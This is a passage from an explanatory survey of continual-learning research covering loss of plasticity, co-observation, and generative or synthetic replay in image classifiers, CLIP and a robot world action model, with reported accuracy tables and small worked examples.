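On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Flashback Learning raised the class-incremental accuracy of a version of LwF from 16.2% to 21.1%, and that of iCaRL, which replays stored pictures, from 49.8% to 53.2%. Online EWC improved only from 15.8% to 16.3%, so the second pull did little to help it tell apart classes from different stages. In the task-incremental setting, online EWC gained three points. The largest gain in final accuracy was for BEEF-Compress, a method that adds new parts to the network. Its accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 74.6% to 79.8%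 when training started with half the classes.

Mahmoodi and colleagues also report that Flashback Learning beats ANCL, but their comparison cannot show which method is better because they took the ANCL scores from Kim and colleagues' earlier paper, where the baselines were different. In their comparison, a replay method called LUCIR scores 63.2% alone and 60.2% with ANCL, so ANCL appears to make it worse. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, LUCIR scored 56.1% alone, so ANCL improved it by 4.1 points.

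### Networks can become worse at learning without a penalty

A network can also lose plasticity after long training without any penalty. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect. One of its tests, Continual ImageNet, is a long sequence of tasks in which a network learns to distinguish two randomly chosen classes of photograph. The tasks are equally difficult on average, so a steady fall in accuracy on each new task means the network is getting worse at learning.

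*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if it can no longer learn new information as effectively as a fresh network of the same design. This is a different problem from forgetting, because a network that has lost plasticity may still perform well on its old tasks.

They identify two traps that ordinary gradient descent cannot escape. The first involves the ReLU, a common type of neuron that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If the input is negative for every example, small changes to the neuron's incoming weights don't affect the loss, so the gradients for those weights are zero and training never changes them.

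In the second trap, two neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights. They produce the same output and receive the same gradient, so every update leaves them identical and they continue to act as one neuron. Joudaki and colleagues prove that the trap also exists under looser conditions, where individual weights differ but certain sums of weights match.

The test of the second trap started with a trained network and built a wider version of it from copied neurons. The copies did not separate under either ordinary gradient descent or Adam, a popular alternative. In simple networks, adding a little noise to the gradients in a single step was enough to start separating them. Dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, also separated them. Vision transformers also left the trap but stayed close to it.

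Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which resets little-used neurons during training. Resetting gives a stuck neuron new random weights and makes a copied neuron different from its duplicate, so it could fix either problem.

Continual backpropagation is a remedy for lost plasticity, but its resets may also make the network forget, because a neuron that the current task barely uses may still matter to an earlier one. Accuracy on each new task does not measure this forgetting, so the network must be tested again on its earlier tasks.

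### Does plasticity decline when tasks change gradually?

Most tests of plasticity switch tasks abruptly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) tested whether this abruptness causes part of the loss of plasticity. In one experiment, they trained a small network to memorise random labels for MNIST digits, then new random labels for the same images, and so on. With abrupt changes and no method for preserving plasticity, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks.

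In the gradual version, the labels changed in small steps. The target shifted from the old label to equal weights on all ten digits, and then to the new label. A quarter of the way through, it was 0.55 for the old label and 0.05 for each of the others. With 50 steps between one set of labels and the next, accuracy stayed nearly perfect for most of the experiment and dropped slightly after task 35. With only two steps, accuracy still fell substantially, though less than under an abrupt change.

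A small language model showed the same pattern when it learned a series of ciphers. Liu and Mou made the change gradual by mixing examples of the old and new ciphers and increasing the share of the new. They explain the results with a theory in which each small change shifts the loss only slightly, so the best weights stay close to the current ones and gradient descent can follow them. An abrupt change can leave the network stuck at poor weights.

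How much plasticity a network loses also depends on the test. When the tasks used shuffled pixels with meaningful labels, an unprotected network's test accuracy fell by only about 10 points over 100 tasks. Tests with abrupt changes and random labels may exaggerate the loss in ordinary use. But Liu and Mou did not compare gradual change with continual backpropagation, so their results do not show which works better.

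Gradual change does not prevent forgetting either. Halfway between two sets of random labels, the network is trained to give every digit the same probability, which erases the old labels before the new ones appear. Mixing in old examples is less destructive, but it requires access to the old data and amounts to temporary replay.

### Estimating the plasticity that remains

The direct way to measure plasticity is to train the network on new tasks, which takes time and needs suitable data. Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, proposes a quicker estimate from synthetic inputs. Each input is a picture of randomly placed rectangles and circles on a coloured background. Cheng samples a label for each picture from the network's own predicted probabilities, then calculates how strongly the loss on these labels would push the weights, without changing them.

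This works as an estimate because a small step of size $\epsilon$ along the gradient lowers the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the squared length of the gradient. A long gradient means that one small update could go a long way towards memorising the random labels. Cheng proves that

$$R\geq \epsilon\;\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta L\|^2\right]+O(\epsilon^2)$$

where $R$, the "local redundancy", measures how wide a range of predictions the network could reach with one small step. The last term is negligible when the step is small.

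For labels drawn from the model, the expected squared gradient equals the Fisher information summed over all the weights and pictures. EWC looks at the Fisher information for each weight and holds the weight still if the value is high, whereas Cheng treats a high total as a sign that the network can still change.

Cheng tested the estimate on 3,000 tasks from Continual ImageNet, using it after each task to predict average accuracy on the next ten, all of which used real photographs. With the general trend over time removed, the estimate's correlation with that accuracy was 0.089. The correlation was 0.073 for the next best measure, the distance of the weights from their starting values, and 0.034 for the share of inactive neurons.

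The new estimate was therefore the best of a group of weak predictors. A correlation of 0.089 accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation in accuracy, far too little to predict how well a network will learn its next few tasks. The estimate may be more useful for choosing between saved versions of the same model. In tests on time series, the version with the highest estimate performed better on new data than the one with the lowest validation loss.

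### What a network misses when it trains on data separately

Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-observation* that a network that forgot nothing and never became worse at learning would still fall short of one trained on all the data together. Some useful features help only when the network can compare examples from different stages of training. When it sees only one part of the data, it can rely on simpler features that work well enough there, and keeping those features perfectly would not help it find the better ones. Hess and colleagues call the benefit of seeing the data together "co-observation".

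To test this, they divided image collections at random into four equal parts, each with the same mixture of classes. They then compared four ways of training. In every case, they froze the resulting features and trained a new linear classifier on all the data, so that a biased output layer could not affect the result. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained on each part in turn | 64.6 | 78.3 |
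| Combined features of the networks saved after each part | 70.4 | 80.6 |
| One network that continued training on all the data so far | 74.3 | 82.8 |
| One network trained once on all the data | 75.2 | 83.7 |

The method in the second row forgets nothing, because the features from every stage remain available. Hess and colleagues therefore attribute the 5.8 points between the first two rows on CIFAR-100 to forgetting, the next 3.9 points to co-observation, and the last 0.9 to loss of plasticity. Compressing the combined features to the size of a single network's made almost no difference, so having more features does not explain the second row's score.

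In a smaller experiment, a network learned to sort clean digits into odd and even, and noisy digits into low and high. The test was to sort noisy digits into odd and even, which requires combining what the two tasks teach. Training on both tasks together gave better features for this test than training on them separately and saving a network after each.

The experiments show that perfectly preserving saved networks is not enough to prevent a loss when a model learns from datasets one at a time. This matters because most practical methods preserve even less. The results do not prove that such a loss is unavoidable. By the reasoning behind EWC, a learner that could store and update the exact posterior would lose nothing by seeing the datasets separately, whereas a saved network records only one setting of the weights that suited the data so far.

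Replay can recover some of what is missing, since it trains the network on old and new examples together. On ImageNet-100, replaying 6,250 stored pictures from each earlier part matched the saved networks' accuracy of 80.6%. Replaying 12,500 raised accuracy to 81.3%, which closed about a third of the gap to the network trained on all the data so far. LwF, which had no old pictures, reached 79.9%. The amount of replay needed also depended on the training method. With I-JEPA, which learns from images without labels, the network was about three points below the saved networks with 6,250 pictures per part and only 0.4 points above them with 12,500.

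## Can generated examples of old tasks replace the real ones?

Replaying generated examples worked about as well as replaying real ones on images of simple digits and in a recent robotics experiment. Generated examples have often done much worse than real ones when a network learns classes of photographs in stages, partly because the network can learn to tell generated pictures from real ones instead of telling the classes apart.

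### Random inputs

In Robins's pseudorehearsal, the network replays random inputs paired with its own earlier answers, so it doesn't need a generator. Ans and Rousset report that this significantly reduced interference in Robins's tests.

A linear model shows what random inputs protect. Suppose the old weights are $w^*$, the current weights are $w$, and each number in a random input $x$ is independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared change in the output is then

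$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w\cdot x-w^*\cdot x)^2\right]=\sum_i(w_i-w_i^*)^2$$

This is the L2 weight penalty from earlier, so random inputs discourage changes to every weight equally, including weights that could change without harming the old task. Replaying the real old input leaves those weights free to change, as in the two-weight example.

Random pixels are a poor substitute for real images in deep, nonlinear networks. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a network on a series of tasks using images of digits with shuffled pixels. Replaying random noise, paired with the old network's outputs, did not reduce forgetting.

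### Deep generative replay

Shin and colleagues replaced the noise with images from a trained generator. Their method, deep generative replay, works as follows:

1. Train a generator and a classifier on the first task.
2. When a new task arrives, keep frozen copies of both.
3. Sample images from the old generator, and label them with the old classifier's outputs.
4. Train the new generator on a mixture of these images and the new task's real ones.
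5. Train the new classifier on the same mixture, with the real labels for the real images.
6. Discard the old copies and the real data, and repeat for the next task.

The classifier's loss is

$$L=r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{new}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]+(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{\text{old}}}\big[\ell(f(x'),f_{\text{old}}(x'))\big]$$

Here $f$ is the new classifier, $f_{\text{old}}$ is the old one, $G_{\text{old}}$ is the old generator, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. $r$ is the weight on the new task. For example, setting $r$ to 1/3 during the third task would give all three tasks equal weight.

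The generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. One learns to produce images that the other classifies as real, while the other learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

On the shuffled digits, generative replay kept accuracy close to its full level on every task. In another test, a classifier learned handwritten digits and then photographs of house numbers, or the reverse. Generated images preserved accuracy on the first task as well as real ones did when the old classifier labelled both. The network without replay did slightly better on the new task because it trained only on that task.

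Shin and colleagues argue that a perfect generator would make their method equivalent to training on all the real data. This equivalence also requires a perfect old classifier, because the old classifier labels the generated images. If it mislabels 5% of old images, it will also mislabel about 5% of a perfect generator's images, and the new classifier will train on those mistakes.

Generated images also helped Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which normally compares the old and new networks' outputs only on the new task's inputs. When a network learned to recognize house numbers and then handwritten digits, ordinary LwF lost accuracy on house numbers. Feeding it generated images of house numbers prevented most of that loss. This fits Li and Hoiem's finding that handwritten digits provide too little information about how a network responds to photographs.

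The generator also has to keep learning, and it can forget old tasks. It trains partly on examples generated by its previous version, so errors can build up over many rounds.

### Replaying internal features

Ordinary generative replay had prevented forgetting on toy problems, even in class-incremental learning, but it was difficult to scale up. Realistic photographs are harder to generate than digits, so van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias replayed internal features instead of images in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (2020).

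*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* explains that this method builds the generator into the classifier. Feedback connections run backwards through the network and generate features like those an old image would produce. The later layers then train on these features along with the features of new images.

Features can be easier to generate because they leave out detail that the classifier does not need. A small colour picture from CIFAR-100 contains 3,072 numbers, which the ResNet described earlier reduces to 512 features.

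However, replayed features train only the layers after the point where they enter the network. If the earlier layers change, a real picture of a cat will produce different features from the ones being replayed. The earlier layers must stay nearly fixed or have some other protection. Keeping them nearly fixed may hinder new learning only slightly in a well-trained image classifier, since Ramasesh and colleagues found that such a network could learn a second task with its earliest layers frozen.

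### Recovering images from the classifier

Another approach recovers old examples from the classifier itself. *Always Be Dreaming*, by Smith and colleagues (2021), trains a generator to turn random noise into images that the frozen old classifier assigns to the old classes. This training relies only on the classifier and uses none of the old data.

ReCL, from Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, needs no generator and looks for the training images in the weights. In certain kinds of network, long training by gradient descent leads to weights that are approximately a weighted sum of gradients on the training examples:

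$$\theta\approx\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output, $x_i$ is a training image, and $\lambda_i$ is its weight in the sum. ReCL starts with random images and adjusts the pixels and $\lambda_i$ until the two sides match as closely as possible.

In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. If the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) and learns that (1, 0) should give 1, its weights end at (1, 0), which is the direction of its only training input. With many examples, different sets of inputs could produce the same two weights. A large network has far more weights, and each one narrows down what the training images could have been.

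Janetzky and colleagues tested ReCL on five class-incremental tasks with two classes each and 100 training images per class. Average final accuracy, in per cent, was:

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 50.3 | 15.9 |
| ReCL | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| Small store of real images | 68.6 | 21.1 |
| Both | 71.9 | 22.5 |

ReCL beat the small store of real digits, but neither method did well on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where a network that could classify only the latest pair of classes would score 20%. The theory behind ReCL does not cover many modern designs, such as ResNet. ReCL still raised a ResNet's accuracy by about 3% in a domain-incremental test, though backward transfer became slightly worse.

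Privacy is a common reason for deleting old data and replaying generated examples instead. ReCL generates its examples by adapting an attack designed to extract training images from a network, so the more closely they match the originals, the less privacy the deletion provides.

### Using a pretrained image generator

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion can already draw many everyday objects, so a researcher may only need to keep the names of the old classes. In *Class-Incremental Learning using Diffusion Model for Distillation and Replay* (2023), Jodelet, Liu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with each class's name and dictionary definition. Without the definition, "apple" could produce pictures of the technology company's products instead of the fruit.

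They trained a network called LUCIR on half of CIFAR-100's classes and then on the rest in ten stages. Final accuracy depended on what the network replayed:

| Replayed images per old class | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 20 real | 51.4 |
| 20 generated | 21.8 |
| 100 generated | 27.9 |
| 500 generated | 32.6 |

Even 500 generated images were far less useful than 20 real ones, but generated images worked better as a supplement to real ones. With five real images per class and 25 stages, adding generated images raised the final accuracy of another method, iCaRL, from 20.3% to 40.4%. In tests with LUCIR, 50 generated images per class helped, and using more than 1,000 made little further difference.

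The gap between replaying real and generated images also depends on the number of training stages. *DR.WILSS* (Marx, Barbato and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to label every pixel of a photograph. When a network learned 15 classes and then five more together, it scored 70.6 with generated replay and 71.2 with real replay. When it learned ten classes and then ten more one at a time, it scored 31.7 with generated replay and 57.7 with real replay.

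Using a generator that makes better-looking images did not improve the results. In a test that started with 15 classes and added five more one at a time, the score was 60.4 with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 47.4 with the larger Stable Diffusion XL. The generators had been fine-tuned with LoRA on a few representative old photographs, which made their images more like the training data. Without fine-tuning, the score with Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 55.5.

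### Protecting a model that matches images with text

Generated images can also protect abilities that a model gained from data the researcher never had. In *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 11 image collections in turn. Their method, GIFT, is meant to preserve both what CLIP learned from those collections and its original ability to classify images from unfamiliar ones.

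Before each task, Stable Diffusion generates 1,000 images from simple prompts such as "a photo of a cat". The prompts use class names from earlier tasks and from ImageNet, which stands in for CLIP's unavailable original data. For each batch of images and captions, the old and new models score how well every image matches every caption. A KL penalty keeps the new model's scores close to the old model's. A smaller term rewards matching each image with its own caption, which can correct the old model's mistakes.

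GIFT also adds a weight penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation (EWC), but it recalculates the importance of each weight from the generated data throughout training. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| | Collections not yet used for training | All 11 collections at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| L2 penalty | 61.0 | 75.9 |
| GIFT | 69.3 | 86.0 |

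Copying the old model's scores improved accuracy more than using the captions as labels. When each was added separately to the L2 penalty, copying the scores raised final accuracy to 84.7%, and using the captions raised it to 78.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the old model's scores carry more information and are less sensitive to flaws in the images.

Another experiment compared generated images with real ones, using a version of GIFT without the changing weight penalty. With 1,000 real ImageNet images per task, final accuracy was 84.0%. With 1,000 generated images, it was 85.0% when they covered both ImageNet and old-task classes, but 83.7% when they covered only ImageNet classes. The advantage therefore came from including the old tasks. The experiment did not compare generated images of those tasks with stored real ones.

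The results also support using generated inputs to estimate which weights matter. A fixed penalty based on 256 generated examples reached 86.2% accuracy at the end of training, about the same as the changing penalty. It did slightly worse on collections that CLIP had not yet trained on (68.0% versus 69.3%).

### When a network learns to detect generated images

In class-incremental learning with generative replay, all the pictures of old classes are generated, while the pictures of new classes may all be real. A network can then reduce its training loss by learning to tell generated pictures from real ones. If it does, it later assigns real pictures of old classes to new classes.

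*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) describes this failure and proposes a remedy called DREAM, which treats a picture's features as the sum of three parts: the class, the signs of being real or generated, and noise.

Here is a made-up example with two features. The first is −1 for a cat and 1 for a horse. The second is −3 for a generated picture and 3 for a real one. The network trains on generated cats, at (−1, −3), and real horses, at (1, 3). A boundary halfway between them classifies a picture as a horse if

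$$x_1+3x_2>0$$

This is correct for every training picture. But a real cat has the features (−1, 3), which give a score of 8, so the network classifies it as a horse.

DREAM finds the misleading feature by also generating pictures of the new classes. Real horses are at (1, 3) and generated horses at (1, −3), so they differ only in the second feature. DREAM shrinks such differences by 80%, which moves the generated cats to (−1, −0.6) and the real horses to (1, 0.6). The boundary becomes $x_1+0.6x_2=0$, and a real cat, now at (−1, 0.6), scores −0.64, so the network correctly classifies it as a cat.

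Real networks have many features, so DREAM does this in three steps. It first subtracts the average features of real pictures from the features of each real picture, and does the same for generated ones. It then finds the main directions in which real and generated pictures of the same new class differ, and shrinks the features along those directions. Finally, it adds a loss that pulls the features of generated pictures towards the average features of real pictures of the same class. The corrections for old classes rely on generation changing their features in the same way as it changes those of new classes.

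The researchers tested DREAM on CIFAR-100 in ten equal stages. The table shows accuracy averaged over all the stages, which is usually higher than final accuracy:

| | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7 |
| LwF | 30.7 |
| Raw generative replay | 33.3 |
| *Always Be Dreaming* | 54.0 |
| DREAM | 69.7 |
| All data together | 70.5 |

Raw replay used the same pictures as DREAM, so poor image quality cannot explain most of its failure. It also classified pictures well when given the stage each one came from, but without that information it assigned most real pictures of old classes to the newest stage. The output layer's usual bias towards new classes could produce a similar pattern, but correcting for differences between real and generated pictures had a large effect. Subtracting the averages raised accuracy from 33.3% to 41.0%, and shrinking the misleading directions as well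 raised it to 67.7%.

Completely removing those directions reduced DREAM's accuracy to 56.9%, because they also contained information about the classes. Replacing the Qwen-Image generator with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

The same difference between real and generated images is harder to remove when the network's task is to detect it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes*, studied networks that distinguish real faces from fake ones. Replaying generated faces labelled "real" worked when the replay generator differed enough from the one that made the fakes. When the two generators were similar, the network did much worse, although the generated faces were of comparable quality.

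### Regenerating a robot's experience

*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the closest match to real replay. It studies a world action model, which predicts both what a robot's cameras will see and how the robot should move. Given only an old instruction, the model can generate a complete "rollout", a video of the task together with the robot's actions.

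Raw rollouts had two faults. The model could not detect when a task was finished, so it kept generating pointless movements. The actions also gradually stopped matching the video, because the model based each new prediction on its own earlier ones.

To fix the first fault, the researchers use a separate vision-language model to find where the task ends, cut off the rest, and discard failed attempts. To fix the second, they run the generated actions in a simulator containing only the robot, compare its motion there with its motion in the video, and keep the 20 best matches out of 40 rollouts. They generate these rollouts soon after the model learns each task and reuse them at every later stage.

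The main tests used four sequences of ten simulated tasks. Here, forgetting is the average fall in success on a task between the time the model learned it and all later stages, in percentage points:

| | Final success (%) | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 12.5 | 80.2 |
| EWC | 13.3 | 78.6 |
| LwF | 14.9 | 77.4 |
| Raw generated rollouts | 70.4 | 16.5 |
| Corrected generated rollouts | 92.7 | 2.3 |
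| Real demonstrations | 94.6 | 0.1 |

The corrected rollouts reduced forgetting by 97% compared with sequential training. On a real robot learning to make five kinds of sandwich, they reduced it by about 95%, from 65.6 points to 3.5, while real demonstrations reduced it to 2.3.

Both corrections were necessary. In one of the four sequences, the final success rate was 76.1% with raw rollouts. Cutting the rollouts at the end of the task raised it to 80.8%, while filtering them without cutting lowered it to 70.8%. With both, it was 94.0%. The extra movements after the end of the task may have made the consistency scores unreliable.

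The researchers also checked whether those scores identified usable rollouts. They generated 400 rollouts from real starting images and carried out the actions in a full simulation. The actions completed the task in 82.5% of the most consistent fifth of rollouts, but in 41.2% of the least consistent fifth.

Fang and colleagues found that forgetting mostly affected the actions. After sequential training on one more task, the model kept only 8% of its original ability to choose actions from real video, but 78% of its original score for predicting video from real actions. Because the video can remain convincing when the actions are wrong, it is weak evidence that a rollout is safe to replay.

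The robot was also given an instruction that specified the task, unlike the image classifiers. It didn't have to infer the task from whether the input looked generated, so the shortcut that made raw image replay fail was probably much less of a problem.

### What generators cost and what they bring in

Generated replay can save storage when the old dataset is huge, but it doesn't in many of these tests. The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 take up about 154 megabytes uncompressed, while Stable Diffusion takes up a few gigabytes. Generating images also takes time. Marx and colleagues needed 18 hours on one graphics processor to make 9,568 images, without common methods for speeding it up. Training on these images alongside the new ones doubled the next stage's training time from 40 minutes to 80.

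A pretrained generator also brings in outside data. Stable Diffusion learned to generate cats from a vast collection of other people's pictures, not from the old training set. Jodelet and colleagues openly treat it as an external data source. Wu and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's original training data overlap with CLIP's, which helps its images replace the data CLIP was trained on.

Some comparisons in the table of results for DREAM are unfair because LwF and the network with no protection had no access to the generator's outside knowledge. DREAM also stored detailed descriptions of the old images, including colours, poses and backgrounds, to use as prompts. Its result shows that generated pictures can support high accuracy, but part of the gain may come from extra information about the classes. That information cannot explain the gain from DREAM's corrections, because raw replay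 had it too.

A generator pretrained on outside data is useful if the goal is simply a better classifier, but less so when the old data are unlike anything in its training set. A general image generator may produce convincing cats but poor imitations of a hospital's scans. The hospital could fine-tune the generator on its scans before deleting them, but the generator might then reproduce private details.

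The robotics comparison is fairer because every method started from the same pretrained model. The rollouts also came from the model that had learned the tasks, but the corrections needed an outside vision-language model and one human-marked example per task. Without that example, the outside model's accuracy at finding where tasks ended fell from 91% to 78%.

### How replay can increase forgetting

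Even perfect copies of real examples can increase forgetting if they cover too little of the old task. A linear model with three weights is enough to prove this.

Suppose the old inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and both should give 0. The old weights are (0, 0, 1), which fit both examples. The new input, (2, 1, 1), should also give 0, but the model gives 1. Gradient descent moves the weights to the nearest point that fits all the examples in training:

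| Replayed old examples | Final weights | Total squared error on old examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.33, −0.17, 0.83) | 0.14 |
| First only | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Second only | (−0.4, 0, 0.8) | 0.16 |
| Both | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Replaying only one of the two old examples causes more total forgetting than replaying neither. The replayed example keeps one weight fixed, so the other two have to change more to correct the new output. This removes the error on the replayed example but increases the error on the other old example by a larger amount. Replaying both examples eliminates forgetting.

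This proves only that replay can be harmful. In most of the experiments above, even flawed replay was better than none. But the same problem could arise if a generator drew excellent pictures of some kinds of cat and left out others. Checking the quality of each picture would not reveal what was missing, so a researcher would also need to test the network on real examples from across the old task.

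## Do models forget more when the new training data are synthetic?

Models sometimes forget more when the new training data are synthetic, but few experiments can show that this is because the data are synthetic. In the best comparison available, networks trained mostly on generated pictures forgot more than networks trained on real ones, though much of their lower accuracy came from learning less initially. With pictures of simple digits, realistic generated pictures caused about as much forgetting as real ones, and pictures designed for the purpose caused less.

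### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate the effect of synthetic data, a researcher would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same number of examples and the same settings. One copy would learn from real examples and the other from generated ones. The researcher would then run the same tests on both copies, using real examples of the earlier tasks.

Because final accuracy mixes forgetting with poor learning, the researcher would also need each copy's accuracy just after it learned each task.

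Many comparisons of synthetic and real training data do not measure forgetting. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared fine-tuning CLIP on images generated by Stable Diffusion with fine-tuning it on real images from Stable Diffusion's training data. The real images worked better, but the experiment measured only how well CLIP learned the new tasks.

Whether real or synthetic training data give higher accuracy can depend on which real images are used for testing. In *GenOL*, Seo, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a sequence of classes using either human-labelled photographs or generated pictures. Training on photographs gave higher final accuracy on other photographs (62.0% against 55.4%), but training on generated pictures gave higher accuracy on paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes (33.7% against 20.9%).

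### Image streams contaminated with generated pictures

Wang, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing with Synthetic Data Contamination in Online Continual Learning*, come close to a fair test of whether synthetic data increase forgetting. They replaced a share of the pictures in four image collections with generated pictures of the same classes, keeping the total number of pictures and the training method the same. They trained a ResNet from scratch, introducing the classes in stages. The model saw each new picture once but could replay a limited number of stored ones. They tested it only on real pictures.

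The table compares plain replay on two data streams, one fully real and one 80% generated. Relative forgetting is roughly the percentage of a task's accuracy that the network has lost by the end. All figures are percentages.

| | Final accuracy, real → 80% generated | Accuracy just after learning | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.9 → 54.2 | 80.1 → 74.2 | 20.3 → 25.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.7 → 31.3 | 50.5 → 43.2 | 23.9 → 27.3 |
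| TinyImageNet | 25.1 → 11.3 | 64.4 → 47.3 | 61.8 → 76.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | 33.4 → 23.6 | 53.9 → 45.2 | 39.4 → 48.4 |

The network trained with generated pictures learned each task less well than the one trained without them, and then forgot a larger share of what it had learned. On CIFAR-100, its final accuracy would have been about 33% if it had forgotten only the same share as the other network, so poorer learning explains most of the fall from 38.7% to 31.3%. On TinyImageNet, the same calculation gives about 18%, so poorer learning and greater forgetting contributed roughly equally to the fall.

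The 3.5-point increase in forgetting on CIFAR-100 is about as large as the variation between single runs, although each figure averages ten runs. The effect also depends on the replay method. On ImageNet-100, relative forgetting rose from 42.3% to 53.7% with DER++, but only from 4.7% to 4.9% with OCM. Models trained with OCM had little to forget, because their accuracy just after learning each task was only about 20%.

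Contamination affected the replay memory as well as the new pictures, so generated data were playing both roles at once. To see how much the memory mattered, Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of which pictures were real to control what the network stored. With an 80% generated stream on CIFAR-100, final accuracy was:

| Pictures in the replay memory | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Real only | 38.13 |
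| Random selection | 31.33 |
| Generated only | 22.01 |
| Fully real stream, for comparison | 38.70 |

Keeping only real pictures in memory and replaying them often almost eliminated the damage, even though the stream contained only a fifth as many real pictures as the clean stream. This does not show that the generated pictures in the stream were harmless, because the network barely trained on them. Each training step combined ten pictures from the stream with 64 from memory. With only real pictures in memory, about 89% of the pictures in a typical step were real, compared with 20% for a random memory and 3% for a memory of only generated pictures.

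### Why the generated pictures taught less

Wang and colleagues found that the network was usually more certain about generated pictures than real ones. They measured this with entropy, which is low when one class gets almost all the probability:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropies of the network's predictions for the generated pictures peaked close to zero, which indicates high confidence. For comparison, probabilities of 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog" have an entropy of 0.06, while 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67. The entropies were probably low because the pictures lacked diversity, since every picture of a class came from one simple prompt, such as "an image of a helicopter". Confident correct answers produce very small gradients, so the network learns little from another similar picture.

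The model's internal features also differed between real and generated pictures. Generated pictures of a class formed a tight cluster, while real ones spread out more and did not line up with it. A boundary that separates the generated clusters perfectly can therefore misclassify real pictures. This differs from the shortcut in class-incremental replay, where a model can use a picture's generated look to tell that it belongs to an old class. Here, old and new classes each contained both real and generated pictures.

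Wang and colleagues' remedy, ESRM, tries to fix both problems without being told which pictures are real. It fills the memory as follows:

1. Discard the half of each incoming batch with the lowest entropy.
2. Decide at random whether each remaining picture enters the memory. If it does, pick a random stored picture.
3. Find the class of that stored picture, and replace the lowest-entropy stored picture in the same class.

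ESRM also adds a loss that pulls together the features of high-entropy and low-entropy pictures of the same class, and does the same for new and stored pictures. Another loss term discourages overconfident predictions. Entropy is only a rough guide to which pictures are real. In one test, a randomly chosen real picture had higher entropy than a randomly chosen generated one about 71% of the time.

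On CIFAR-100, 80% contamination lowered ESRM's final accuracy from 47.7% to 44.5%, a much smaller fall than with plain replay. With contaminated data, replacing entropy selection with random selection reduced accuracy to 42.6%, while storing only real pictures, which requires knowing which ones are real, raised it to 46.9%. Entropy selection therefore achieved a little under half of the improvement over random selection that came from storing only real pictures.

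ESRM mostly helps the model learn new tasks rather than remember old ones. On the contaminated stream, accuracy just after learning each task was 59.5% with ESRM and 43.2% with plain replay, while relative forgetting was similar, at 25.2% with ESRM and 27.3% with plain replay. On clean data, ESRM forgot more than plain replay. Wang and colleagues note that people usually write more varied prompts than theirs, so generated pictures from the internet may be less repetitive.

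### Damage to features learned from real photographs

Those networks started untrained. If a network has been pretrained on real pictures, training it on synthetic ones can damage the features it has already learned. Two earlier studies examined this with networks pretrained on ImageNet's photographs. The networks had to learn 12 classes from 3D renderings with unrealistic textures and lighting, and recognise those classes in real photographs.

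Chen, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Syn-to-Real Generalization*, trained one network on rendered pictures and another on an equal number of real ones. They scored how tightly each network's features clustered, with lower scores meaning more varied features. The score rose from 0.25 before the new training to 0.34 in the network trained on real pictures and 0.44 in the one trained on rendered pictures, so training on rendered pictures reduced the variety more.

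They then compared several ways of protecting the ImageNet features while training on rendered pictures:

| Method | Accuracy on real photographs (%) |
|---|---|
| Train all the weights without a penalty | 49.3 |
| Train only the new output layer | 53.3 |
| L2 penalty on weight changes | 56.4 |
| Penalty on feature changes | 57.1 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 57.6 |
| KL penalty on output changes | 61.1 |
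| Contrastive method | 64.1 |

Leaving the old features untouched worked better than changing them freely, so unrestricted training probably damaged features needed to classify real photographs. The penalties worked better still, because they allowed some useful changes. The contrastive method keeps each picture's features close to those from the reference model, but also pushes the features of different pictures apart, which counters the collapse. These results are indirect evidence of forgetting, since the test covered the 12 new classes, not the original ImageNet task.

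Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) introduced the KL penalty in *Automated Synthetic-to-Real Generalization*. They found that a low learning rate or early stopping also helped, and suggested that both worked by preserving ImageNet knowledge. Adding the penalty improved the final results at every learning-rate setting they tried, even the low ones.

### Finding skills for AI agents

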